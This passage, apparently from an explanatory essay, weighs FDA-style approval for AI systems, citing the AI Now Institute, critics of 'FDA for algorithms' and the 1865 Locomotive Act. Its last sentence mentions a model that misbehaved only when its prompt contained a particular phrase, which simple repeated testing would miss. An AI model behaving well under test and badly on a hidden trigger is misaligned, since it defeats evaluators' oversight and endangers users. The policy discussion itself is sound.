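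Another difference from medicine, according to the AI Now Institute, is that the buyer of an AI system is often not the person at risk. For example, an employer chooses the software that ranks applicants and may be content with a system that is unfair to some of them. A trial would therefore have to measure what happens to the applicants.

Critics worry that requiring approval would block useful products. The institute quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who call an "FDA for algorithms" a "recipe for technological stagnation," and it concedes that the FDA's hurdles have reduced competition. Lindsey shares some of this worry, despite his criticism of SB 1047. He cites as a warning Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required someone with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle and limited these vehicles to two miles an hour in towns. Parliament had heavy steam engines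 in mind, but the law also covered the light motor cars that came later, and it lasted until 1896.

How much an approval requirement would slow AI down depends on what counts as enough evidence. The 1938 rule was workable partly because a few animal tests, which any drug company could afford, would have shown that the elixir was poisonous. If the same standard applied to AI, with missing evidence counting against the developer, no general-purpose model could pass today, because nobody knows how to show that one is safe in all its uses. A narrower rule could require developers to run the cheap tests that already exist, and to repeat them after every round of fine-tuning. Asking eight questions a hundred times each would have caught Betley's main model before anyone used it, but not the version that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular phrase.
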